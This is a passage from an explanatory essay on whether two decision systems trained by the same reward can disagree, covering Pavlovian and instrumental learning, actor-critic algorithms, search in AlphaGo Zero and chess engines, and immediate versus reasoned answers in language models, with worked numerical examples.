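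If this is right, the strength of approach depends on more than the value that guides deliberate choice, because the researchers had matched that value. But the effect was small and varied a good deal between people, and some showed the reverse. Immediate rewards did not make people press faster, and an earlier experiment by the same group with a different task had found no effect. No one in the go/no-go task had to choose between a reward now and a larger one later. The experiment supports one part of the explanation of impatience, but it does not show how much of everyday temptation works this way.

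### Shared food, opposed responses

The same reward trains both controllers. A pigeon learns from the same grain that the light predicts food and that pecking loses it, and in the go/no-go model the same coins update all the values. But reward affects only how strongly the Pavlovian controller responds. Unlike the instrumental controller, it does not select approach because approach has been rewarded.

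There is good evidence that the controllers favour different actions at the same moment. The pigeons pecked red less than white, which shows that they had learned to avoid pecking, but they still pecked it. In people the evidence is less direct, because it relies on a model to divide a single choice between the controllers. Brain scans have not helped much. In 2012, Guitart-Masip and colleagues found no area whose activity matched the Pavlovian influence, although people who mastered all four conditions showed more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in stopping movements, when they had to wait.

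Each controller can also drive behaviour. Brown and Jenkins's pigeons pecked even though pecking gained them nothing. People can learn to wait for a gain, or to press to avoid a loss, despite a Pavlovian tendency to do the opposite.

It is less certain how long the disagreement lasts. Two learned estimates of the same quantity tend to converge with experience, but a built-in response has no estimate of its consequences for experience to correct. Its effect on choices can still fade. The 2014 review reports that people given careful instructions and plenty of practice choose correctly on more than 95% of trials, though the prospect of punishment still slows their presses.

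## Actors and critics in reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can read the code of a computer program, whereas they have to infer the controllers in pigeons or people from choices, brain scans and injuries. Many reinforcement-learning programs contain an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good states or actions are. The same reward usually trains both, but in some designs the actor can keep choosing an action that the critic rates lower than another.

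### One error, two updates

The simplest critic stores a value for each state. The actor stores a preference, written h here, for each action in each state, and a higher preference makes an action more likely. With two actions, A and B:

chance of A = e^h(A) / (e^h(A) + e^h(B))

*From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, in which one prediction error updates both parts. With two actions, each step goes as follows:

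1. The actor picks an action at random, according to the current chances.
2. The agent takes the action, receives a reward r and reaches the next state.
3. The program calculates the error, δ = r + γ V(next state) − V(state).
4. The critic adds β × δ to V(state).
5. The actor adds α × δ × (1 − the chance of the action taken) to that action's preference, and subtracts the same amount from the other preference.

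Here α and β are the learning rates of the actor and the critic. A positive δ raises the critic's estimate of the state's value and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. Larger programs replace the stored numbers with neural networks, but both updates still use the same error.

The actor's preferences matter only relative to one another, unlike the critic's values, which estimate reward. Adding 10 to every preference would leave the actor's choices unchanged, but the same change to the values would make the critic's predictions wrong.

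### Scores for states and scores for actions

A critic that scores only states cannot rank actions by itself. For example, an agent might be in a corridor with two doors, one leading to a room that the critic values at 1 and the other to a room that it values at 2. The agent cannot use these values to choose a door unless it knows which door leads where. If the program adds a model of where actions lead, it can score each action as r + γ V(next state).

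Other critics store a value Q for each action in each state, so they can rank the doors without a model, and their ranking can contradict the actor's. The word "critic" covers both designs, which makes the difference easy to miss. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that programs usually learn values for states, even though the theory is often written with values for actions.

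The critic's score for an action normally depends on what the actor will do afterwards. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) restates a standard theorem: if these scores are accurate, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will do at least as well as the actor from every state. So when an accurate critic disagrees with the actor, the actor has room to improve.

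### Following a disagreement until it closes

Suppose the task ends after one choice, and the critic correctly scores A at 1 and B at 2. The actor's preferences are 2.20 for A and 0 for B, so it chooses A 90% of the time. The program sets V(state) to the average score under the actor's current choices, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The actor has a high learning rate of 1 to keep the example short.

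| Action taken | Reward | V(state) before | δ | h(A) − h(B) after | Chance of A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 2.18 | 90% |
| B | 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 64% |
| B | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 | −0.25 | 44% |

Taking A yields slightly less reward than predicted and barely changes the actor. Taking B once changes the actor a lot, and taking it twice makes B the more likely choice. However, an actor that chooses A 90% of the time needs ten choices on average to reach B for the first time, and one that chooses A 99% of the time needs a hundred. The disagreement can last just because the actor rarely tries B.

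A critic that scores actions can avoid this delay, because the actor can learn from B's score without taking B. In *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026), each step moves the actor part of the way towards a policy calculated from the critic's scores. If that policy always chose B and the actor moved a tenth of the way each time, the chance of A would fall to 81%, then 73%, and below half after six steps.

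### Why a disagreement can last

Either method would eventually bring this actor into line with its critic. In practice, several things can keep them apart.

An actor and critic can disagree because they learn at different speeds. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) analyses critics that change rarely but by large amounts. After each jump, an actor that changes gradually has to unlearn preferences that suited the critic's old scores before it can catch up. The paper's remedy is to reset the actor after every jump so that it chooses all actions equally often. If training stopped before an actor had caught up, the disagreement would become permanent.

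The actor and the critic may also retain different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a set of 16 video games. In some agents, the actor and critic shared the neural network layers that turn the screen into a compact internal description. In others, the actor and critic each had their own layers. Compared with the shared layers, the separate actor layers retained 23% more information about which action links one moment to the next and 20% less about which level of the game the agent was playing. The separate critic layers retained 48% less information about the action and 35% more about the level than the shared layers did.

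They explain why with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It earns reward for accepting good parts and rejecting faulty ones, and accepting a faulty part ends the episode. The actor needs to know only whether the current part is good. But if the agent always chooses correctly, its future reward depends only on how many parts are left, so a critic can predict that reward perfectly without knowing whether the current part is good. An agent that knew only what the critic needs, the number of parts left, could do no better than reject everything.

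Garcin and colleagues' critics scored states, so this difference in information did not by itself make actor and critic disagree about actions. If the critic scored actions instead, the difference could keep the two disagreeing, much as the driver's plan and cached value kept diverging because only the plan used the radio announcements.

Another cause is discounting. If an agent's objective is discounted reward, the theory requires multiplying the actor's update at step t by γ^t. With γ at 0.99, an update at step 300 should count about 5% as much as one at the start. Zhang and colleagues report that programmers usually leave this factor out, although the critic still discounts future rewards.

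*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives a small example in which an actor update without the factor γ^t misses an improvement. The agent starts in state 0, and its action, 0 or 1, determines the next state. The actor must use the same probability of action 1 in both states, currently one half, and the discount factor γ is also one half. Under the paper's rewards, action 1 is worth 0.5 less than action 0 in state 0 and 0.5 more in state 1. The agent spends half its time in each state, so without γ^t these differences cancel and the average update is zero. Discounting gives state 0 three quarters of the weight because the agent starts there. Action 1 is then worse on average by 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent would do better to choose it less often.

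The shortcut still often helps. Zhang and colleagues tested it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the actor. On 12 simulated robot tasks, leaving out the factor gave better results on 8, even when they measured discounted reward. They found evidence that late experience helps the network learn useful features. When they reversed the sign of the rewards late in each episode to make late experience misleading, leaving out the factor gave much worse results on 10 of the 12 tasks.

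Finally, programmers may deliberately keep the actor close to past behaviour in offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of records. The critic may badly overrate an action that rarely appears in those records, and the agent cannot try the action to correct the error, so the program penalises the actor for departing from the recorded actions.

With one common penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's past frequency by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger k means a looser penalty. Suppose A made up 90% of the recorded actions and the critic's scores are still 1 for A and 2 for B. A fully trained actor then chooses A 77% of the time with k at 1, and 31% of the time with k at 3. More training doesn't change these figures, so with k at 1 the actor will always favour A even though the critic scores B higher.

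*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) tested loosening the penalty in stages on nine simulated movement tasks, using a chain of four actors, each kept close to the one before. Over a middle range of penalty strengths, the last actor averaged 79.9 points, compared with 41.9 for a single actor. But a chain that kept the later actors close to the first did about as well on average, so the gain may not come from keeping each actor close to the previous one.

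### Values that the actor does not use

Researchers had commonly blamed poor offline learning on poor critics. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this by using the same learned values to produce different policies, a step known as policy extraction. They compared three methods in 15,488 training runs:

- Weighted imitation copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that the critic scores highly.
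- Constrained improvement pushes the actor towards higher scores while penalising departures from the records.
- Sampling imitates the records to generate several candidate actions, then takes the one with the highest score.

Constrained improvement matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. On one simulated walking task, it scored 191, while weighted imitation scored 99 with the same type of critic. The critic evidently contained information that weighted imitation did not transfer to the actor.

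Park and colleagues then let the critic influence choices after training. One method shifts each action the actor proposes a little in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest. The other keeps training the actor, with the critic fixed, on the states the agent meets in use. Both methods improved results on many of the eight tasks tested, often by a wide margin.

In a separate analysis, Park and colleagues found that actors often did well in states like those in the records and badly in unfamiliar ones. The critic may therefore have produced these gains mainly where the actor had learned little about what to do, rather than where it firmly preferred worse actions. Their comparison of extraction methods covered only tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a joint by any amount.

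Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An actor that had learned from its critic in the usual way solved 32% of a set of puzzles. When the critic chose between two of the actor's proposed actions at each step, the agent solved 64%, so the critic could still improve on the trained actor's performance by selection alone.

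Lin and colleagues also replaced the trained actor with one that only imitated the records. Across 30 tasks, the average success rate was 68.49% when the critic chose among this actor's proposals, compared with 47.89% for the usual method. The imitating actor solved almost none of the puzzles alone, but 78% when the critic chose among 16 proposals. But on a task with blocks, success fell from 77% with four proposals to 62% with 32. They think a longer list is more likely to include an odd action that the critic overrates, so the critic can be wrong when it disagrees with the actor.

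### Whether a critic is a controller

A controller must be able to drive behaviour by itself, and most critics are never used that way. *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) treats the critic only as an aid to the actor's search for a good policy. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers who train language models with PPO usually keep the actor and discard the critic.

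A critic affects behaviour during training even if engineers will discard it afterwards. When Garcin and colleagues gave only the critic an extra learning objective, the actor began to visit states that contained more information relevant to that objective. This influence doesn't make the critic a second controller in the finished agent, because the critic is no longer part of that agent.

If an agent keeps its critic, the critic can control which action the agent takes. When there are only a few possible actions, the agent can take the one with the highest Q-value and needs no actor. Something has to propose candidates if there are too many actions to compare, but the critic still controls the choice among them.

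Liu and colleagues kept a language model's critic and used it to guide the model's writing. The actor in such a model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the critic estimates the reward for a partly written text. This critic scores only states, but the state after each action is known exactly, because it is the text so far plus one token. The program can therefore use the critic to compare continuations, which it does in this case by searching several tokens ahead.

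In one test, the model had to continue a gloomy opening in a positive way. After "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", the actor's most likely next word was "bad", while the search guided by the critic selected "person". Across many such openings, this guidance raised the share of positive texts by 34 percentage points. Although the actor and critic had learned from the same reward, the retained critic changed what the actor would have written. Part of the gain came from the search. When the critic only picked the best of 50 finished texts, the share improved little or not at all.

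Other systems use a separately trained critic. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a partly written solution to a mathematics problem would end in a correct answer. The program repeatedly generated long blocks of reasoning and continued from those predicted most likely to succeed. With 256 attempts per problem, it averaged 45.7% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 39.7% for taking the most common answer. Using the predictions only to weight votes among finished answers gave 43.2%, so using them to steer the reasoning added 2.5 points.

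Bhandari and colleagues used a more capable language model as the judge instead of training a critic. It chose among four or eight actions that an agent proposed at each turn of a computer task, and success rates rose by 5–10%. Neither this judge nor Wang's had learned alongside the model it guided, so when such a judge overrules a model, the disagreement is between two separately trained systems, even if both favour correct answers.

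### Training without a critic

Many developers of language models now do without a critic during training too. Instead, the program generates several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the omission of critics to the cost and difficulty of training accurate ones for large models.

Suppose a model generates four answers, and the one correct answer earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.43 here. The correct answer gets a learning signal of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. A related method, leave-one-out, subtracts the average reward of the other three answers from each answer's reward, which gives 1 for the correct answer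 and −0.33 for each wrong one.

Each token in an answer receives the same signal, so training penalizes a correct first step in a wrong solution as much as the mistake that made it wrong. The method also produces no trained critic, so there can be no conflict between the model and a critic, although the model might still contain other processes that favour different answers.

Shan and colleagues argue for bringing critics back in a different form. In their experiments, conventional critics made errors of similar size at 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. Their new critic writes out its reasoning before it rates, from 0 to 10, how likely the actor is to finish the solution correctly. On mathematics problems, actors trained with it outperformed those trained with a conventional critic or with none. Even GPT-5, a much stronger model, made a poor critic when it had little information about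 the actor. A critic has to predict how well a particular actor will do from its current point in the solution, which takes more than the ability to solve the problem.

### The four tests for actors and critics

In the basic algorithm, the actor and critic learn from the same reward and prediction error, but only the critic estimates reward. The actor's preferences, like the value-free habits proposed for mice, do not predict reward, but unlike those habits, they weaken when results are worse than expected. Adding a penalty for departing from past behaviour means that reward is no longer the only influence on the actor's training, and Lin's imitating actor learned without any reward.

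A critic that scores actions can rank them differently from the actor at the same moment, and an engineer can print both rankings. These rankings are much better evidence of disagreement between two controllers than a model fitted to a person's choices. A critic that scores states can rank actions only when the program adds a model of what each action leads to, as Liu and colleagues' program did with text.

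The actor can control behaviour alone, and normally does. The critic can too, if there are few enough actions to compare. Otherwise, it needs a source of candidate actions to evaluate. If engineers discard the critic after training, it can no longer control behaviour.

How long the disagreement lasts depends on the design. The actor in the worked example would come to agree with its critic if the critic's scores were accurate, the agent explored enough and there were no penalty. A tight penalty prevents this however long training continues. Any disagreement that remains when training ends will recur whenever the agent is in the same state, because the actor and critic are no longer learning.

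## Choosing moves with and without search in game-playing programs

An ordinary actor may never come to agree with its critic. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), train for agreement directly. They choose moves by planning ahead, then train their quick first choice to imitate the plan. Even after millions of games, they play far better with planning than without it, which suggests that two controllers that learn from one reward don't have to agree in the end. A well-known theorem proves that cached and planned values become equal, but only under conditions that games like Go do not meet.

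### How search overrules a first choice

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and learned by playing against itself. Its only reward is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A neural network takes the board position as input and produces a probability for each legal move and a value that predicts the result. The program could play the most probable move without any search.

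Instead, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores some possible continuations more than others. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network gives that position a value and gives each move available there a probability.
3. The program adds the new value to the average for every move on the path, and counts one more visit to each.

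In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then picked a move based on how often the search had visited each one.

The score in the first step balances what the search has found against what the network suggested. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses this version for a chess program that follows the AlphaZero design:

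score = Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found after the move, P is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to the position. A move with a high P gets more visits at first, but this advantage shrinks as its visits add up.

Braun's example is a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. Suppose the network gives that move, A, a probability of 0.75 and a safer move, B, 0.25. After 16 visits, 12 have gone to A and 4 to B. The search has found the dangerous reply, so A averages −0.1, while B averages 0.2.

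A: −0.1 + 1.5 × 0.75 × 4/13 = 0.25

B: 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.25 × 4/5 = 0.50

The next visit goes to B. If the averages stay the same, about 700 of the first 800 visits will go to B. The program will then most likely play B, whereas the network alone would have played A.

### Training the network to imitate the search

The program saves the position, the share of visits each move received and the eventual winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

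loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result, v is the value the network predicted, π is a move's share of the visits and p is the network's probability for that move. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's weights small.) In the example, the visit shares are 12.5% for A and 87.5% for B. The second part of the loss is 1.25 with the network's original probabilities. If those probabilities matched the visit shares, it would fall to its minimum of 0.38, and the network would favour B without any search.

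Google DeepMind (2017), which built AlphaGo Zero, described it as "its own teacher". A better network improves the next search, which starts from better guesses and evaluates positions more accurately. That search may find a mistake that the previous one missed, which gives the network something new to imitate. Braun's program concentrates on these cases by training more often on positions where search changed the network's probabilities a lot.

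*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to three games. In a 100-game chess match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and drew the other 72. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the more promising moves.

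### What search still adds after training

On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, close to the 3,144 of the earlier program that had beaten the European Go champion. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185.

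Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the same comparison for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles.

| Program | First choice only | With search | Amount of search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
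| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Braun's program (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |

The two middle rows come from the same tournament. The ratings in the other rows come from different sets of opponents, so only the gaps within a row mean much.

Some of these gaps arise because the programs searched more in the tests than in training. Braun's network learned from searches of 300 to 800 visits, so nobody would expect it to match a search of 100,000. But with only 100 simulations per move, the program rated 2,456, about 800 points higher than when it played the network's first choice without search. The network therefore had not learned to match even a search smaller than those it was trained on.

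The value output can also choose moves, by rating the position after each legal move and picking the best. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, note that this is a search one move deep. Choosing moves this way raised their largest network's rating from 2,347 to 2,385, and in the tournament it raised Leela's from 2,292 to 2,418. So a network's two outputs can rank moves differently before any longer search begins.

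Researchers have since built chess networks meant to play without search. Ruoss and colleagues trained one to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million human games. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. The strongest such network in 2026 uses a design described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) and has a rating of 2,374 against programs. The same design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating with search, so a better network does not make search unnecessary.

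In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) give two reasons why imitating a search is not the best preparation for playing without one. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move when no search will follow. The training games also come from a player that searches, while a network playing alone gets into different positions. Further self-play training without search raised the strongest network's rating by about 17 points at best. Before that training, the network found 99.9% of forced checkmates in one move but 58% of those in five.

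Programs with search remain far stronger than those without it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, although these come from yet another set of opponents.

### Why cached and planned values should meet

The case for eventual agreement is strongest for Q-learning, a model-free method that stores a value Q for each action in each state. After each action, the agent makes this update:

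Q(state, action) ← Q(state, action) + α [r + γ max Q(next state) − Q(state, action)]

The term "max Q(next state)" is the highest stored value of any action in the next state. The agent therefore learns what an action is worth if it acts as well as possible afterwards, regardless of what it does next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent could behave at random while learning the best policy. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that the update also never uses the probabilities of where actions lead.

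Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the stored values approach the optimal ones with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and its rules and rewards do not change.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The agent tries every action in every state endlessly often.
- For each action in each state, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.

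Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum is large enough to correct any initial error, and they shrink fast enough for randomness in the rewards to average out. A constant rate of 0.1 does not meet the condition because it never shrinks, so the values would keep fluctuating if rewards were random.

Exact planning arrives at the same values because both methods solve the same equation, in which each action's value equals its expected reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. If γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two tables of values satisfy the equation, with a largest difference of 10 between them. Putting each table into the right-hand side returns it unchanged, so the largest difference must stay 10. But multiplying by γ shrinks that difference to at most 9, so two different tables cannot both be solutions.

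The controllers can choose the same action before their value estimates are exact. If the best action is worth 1 more than the next best, and each controller's estimates are off by less than 0.5, both will pick the best action.

The two controllers need the same discount factor, which *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes is a constant in the original algorithm. Suppose an agent can have 5 now or 10 three steps later. The later reward is worth 7.29 now if the discount factor is 0.9, but only 3.43 if it is 0.7. Even with perfect knowledge, a controller using 0.9 would wait for the 10 while one using 0.7 would take the 5.

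Planning can also speed up agreement between the two controllers. In Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, the agent learns a model of the world, uses it to generate imaginary steps, and updates its cached values as if those steps were real. The driver who heard about the roadworks could imagine the trip to the barrier three times before leaving work. This would lower the cached value of the usual turn as much as three real failed trips, so the controllers would agree before the driver reached the junction. However, if the radio report was wrong, both controllers would be wrong.

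### When the world keeps changing

Suppose an action has long been worth 10 and an alternative is worth 3. The action's value then suddenly drops to 0. A planner with an updated model would switch at once, but the cached controller selects the actions, and it keeps choosing the old one until its cached value falls below 3. At a learning rate of 0.1, each trial removes a tenth of the cached value, leaving 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n trials. This is 3.14 after 11 trials and 2.82 after 12, so the two controllers favor different actions for 12 choices.

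Now suppose the action's value switches between 0 and 10 every 10 trials, and the planner always has the current value. The agent takes the action on every trial, whatever the controllers favour, to keep the cached value up to date.

| Trials | Worth of the action | Cached value, start to end | Choices on which the controllers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 10 to 3.49 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3.49 to 7.73 | 0 |
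| 21–30 | 0 | 7.73 to 2.69 | 9 |
| 31–40 | 10 | 2.69 to 7.45 | 1 |

The last two rows then repeat with almost the same numbers, so the controllers disagree on about half of all choices for as long as the switching continues. The shrinking learning rates that the theorem requires would not help, because the cached value would settle near the average of 5 and the controllers would disagree on every trial when the action was worth 0. As with the road closures, the agent could avoid this disagreement by storing a separate value for each kind of period.

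If the cached controller made the choices, it would stop taking the action during trials 21–30, when the cached value fell to 2.99. The cached value would then stay at 2.99 even after the action became worth 10 again, so the controllers would disagree throughout every good period.

### Limited capacity, search and experience

The rules of Go and chess never change, but these games have far too many positions for a program to visit them all. A network must use the same weights for every position, so learning about some positions changes its choices in others. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of their network only on puzzles, it solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. Ruoss and colleagues found that larger networks imitated Stockfish better, but they could not say whether size alone would close the gap with Stockfish.

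The planner may be at fault, since it too examines only a few of the possible continuations. In a match against the grandmaster Andrew Tang, an early version of Leela blundered after giving the opponent's correct reply a probability of only 10%. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* estimated that a quarter of a second of thinking time would have prevented the blunder.

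The effect of uneven experience shows up inside Leela's network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Most of these winning moves began a line that sacrificed material, and the network usually played something quieter. Yet in 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose.

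The network did not learn this mistake directly from imitating the search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. They think such positions probably never came up in training, and that the network was applying a preference for safety that works in most games. When they altered its internal activity to weaken that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. With enough search, Leela also finds the winning moves, but the final layer's preference for safety slows the search.

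### When learning makes values worse

The cached values described so far have been slow or incomplete, but they have improved with experience. When a program estimates values with a formula or a network, more learning can make the estimates steadily worse.

A standard example has two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The first state leads to the second, and the second ends the task. The program stores a single number, w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. Suppose w is 1, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The step from the first state to the second gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so w rises to 1.08. This raises the second state's estimate even more, which makes the next error larger. Repeating this update multiplies w by 1.08 each time, so after 100 updates w is about 2,200.

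This can happen if the program learns from records that contain only the first step. A planner with an accurate model would still give the first state a value of 0. If an alternative were worth 3, both controllers would favour it at first, but after 15 updates the cached controller would prefer the first state. If the records contained the second step equally often, each update from that step would multiply w by 0.6, and w would shrink towards 0.

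Fairbank and Alonso (2012), in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, showed that value estimates can also diverge when the agent always takes the action that currently looks best. Their agent starts at 0 on a line, makes two moves, and loses reward for moving and for finishing away from 0, so it should stay still. But when a formula with four adjustable numbers estimated the values, several common algorithms diverged, including methods that learn from the full rewards of each attempt and don't rely on later estimates. The result also applies to an actor and critic if the actor adapts completely to the critic before each of the critic's updates.

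Fairbank and Alonso chose their constants to cause divergence, so they proved that it can happen but not that it is common. AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, although earlier work had suggested that it might oscillate or forget. It trains its value output on the actual winner of each game, which removes the feedback that occurs in the two-state example.

### Does a passing disagreement count?

Someone might accept all this and still say that conflict between controllers trained by the same reward is only temporary. They could mean that each disagreement ends, that the agent eventually stops having disagreements, or that a disagreement that ends was never a real conflict.

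Each disagreement ends if Q-learning's conditions hold, and often even when they don't, as in the example that took 12 trials. But a disagreement can last if the agent stops trying the action, if it uses one cached value for situations that its planner distinguishes, or if its values diverge. The argument doesn't apply to Pavlovian responses, because they contain no estimate of their own consequences that could converge.

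Even if every disagreement between the controllers eventually ends, new ones may keep arising. This can happen in a changing world, as with the switching action, or in a game with fixed rules, as with AlphaGo Zero, where play keeps producing unfamiliar positions and search keeps finding better moves in them. Disagreement would stop altogether only if the agent had nothing left to learn.

Whether a passing disagreement between two controllers is a real conflict depends less on learning than on what we mean by conflict. How long the disagreement lasts helps show whether the agent has a stable division within it, but not whether the controllers favour different actions now. One argument for dismissing the disagreement is that both controllers are trained by the same reward and will agree once the outdated one is updated, but the agent can lose reward before then. Taking the worthless action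 12 times loses 36 points of reward compared with the alternative, and later agreement does not restore them.

In AlphaGo Zero, the first choice guides the search, so a good move with a very low initial probability may get too few visits to be played. The first choice would be easier to dismiss if it never influenced the move.

### The four tests in programs with search

All of AlphaGo Zero's learning derives from wins and losses, but only its value output learns from them directly. Its move probabilities are learned only from the search. Because they record which moves a planner favored, they are more like the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues propose than like cached values. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained learned only from Stockfish's evaluations, not from reward.

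An engineer can print and compare the network's move probabilities and the search's visit counts for the same position. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela solved 88.6% of puzzles without search and 99.6% with it, so search must have changed the move in at least 11% of them. Puzzles are harder than ordinary positions, where the share may be different.

The network can play whole games at a high standard without the search, but the search depends on the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. The two are therefore less independent than the controllers in rats, where either could guide behaviour after damage to the other.

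When the network and the search select different moves, the search determines within seconds which one is played. During training, the network learns to match the results of earlier searches, while new searches find better moves than the network does. Once training stops, the network's remaining mistakes are permanent. It produces the same bad move each time the position comes up, and the search has to find the better one again.

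## Immediate answers and reasoned answers in language models

A game-playing program can play its network's first choice or the result of a longer search. Similarly, a language model can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The two answers sometimes differ, although the same network weights produce both. In chess, a separate search program does the planning, but a language model generates its own reasoning one token at a time. This makes it harder to tell whether the model has two controllers or a single process observed at two different times.

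### Measuring an immediate answer

The simplest way to get an immediate answer is to turn reasoning off, or to tell the model to give only its answer. This shows how the model behaves when people use it that way. Comparing models is harder, because companies' settings differ. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) notes that the lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per question, about a sentence, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639, or several pages.

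Researchers get a forced answer by cutting off a model's chain of thought, adding a prompt for the answer, and reading the probability of each option. By doing this at many points, they can follow a preference as it develops. But the model would normally have gone on reasoning, so a forced answer may be a default rather than a judgement. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made gpt-oss-20b choose one of four directions before it had reasoned at all. It leaned towards "right". It gave the direction it would eventually choose an average probability of 0.66 when that direction was "right", but only 0.14 when it was "up" or "down".

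Researchers can also cut off a model's reasoning partway and have the model write the rest again. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, keeping the first three quarters of each chain of thought. On a set of hard science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached its original answer again 66% of the time when that answer was correct and 22% when it was wrong. This method measures how strongly the retained reasoning determines the final answer, but not which answer the model would give if it had to stop there.

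A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity, called activations, without interrupting the model. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided their model was from its activations near the end of the reasoning so far. Yet when they pushed those activations in a direction associated with a particular action, the model switched to that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push.

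### Which answer the reward trains

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then train it on example answers and often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The reward typically depends on whether the final answer is correct. With methods such as the group-based GRPO, every token in the response can receive the same learning signal, so the reward affects the whole chain of thought. However, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Theater* that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 combined several kinds of reward.

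If a language model always reasons before answering during reward-based training, its immediate answers never earn a reward directly. They depend heavily on pretraining, where the model learned facts and common associations. The reward still changes them indirectly, because each update to the reasoning alters the weights that also produce immediate answers.

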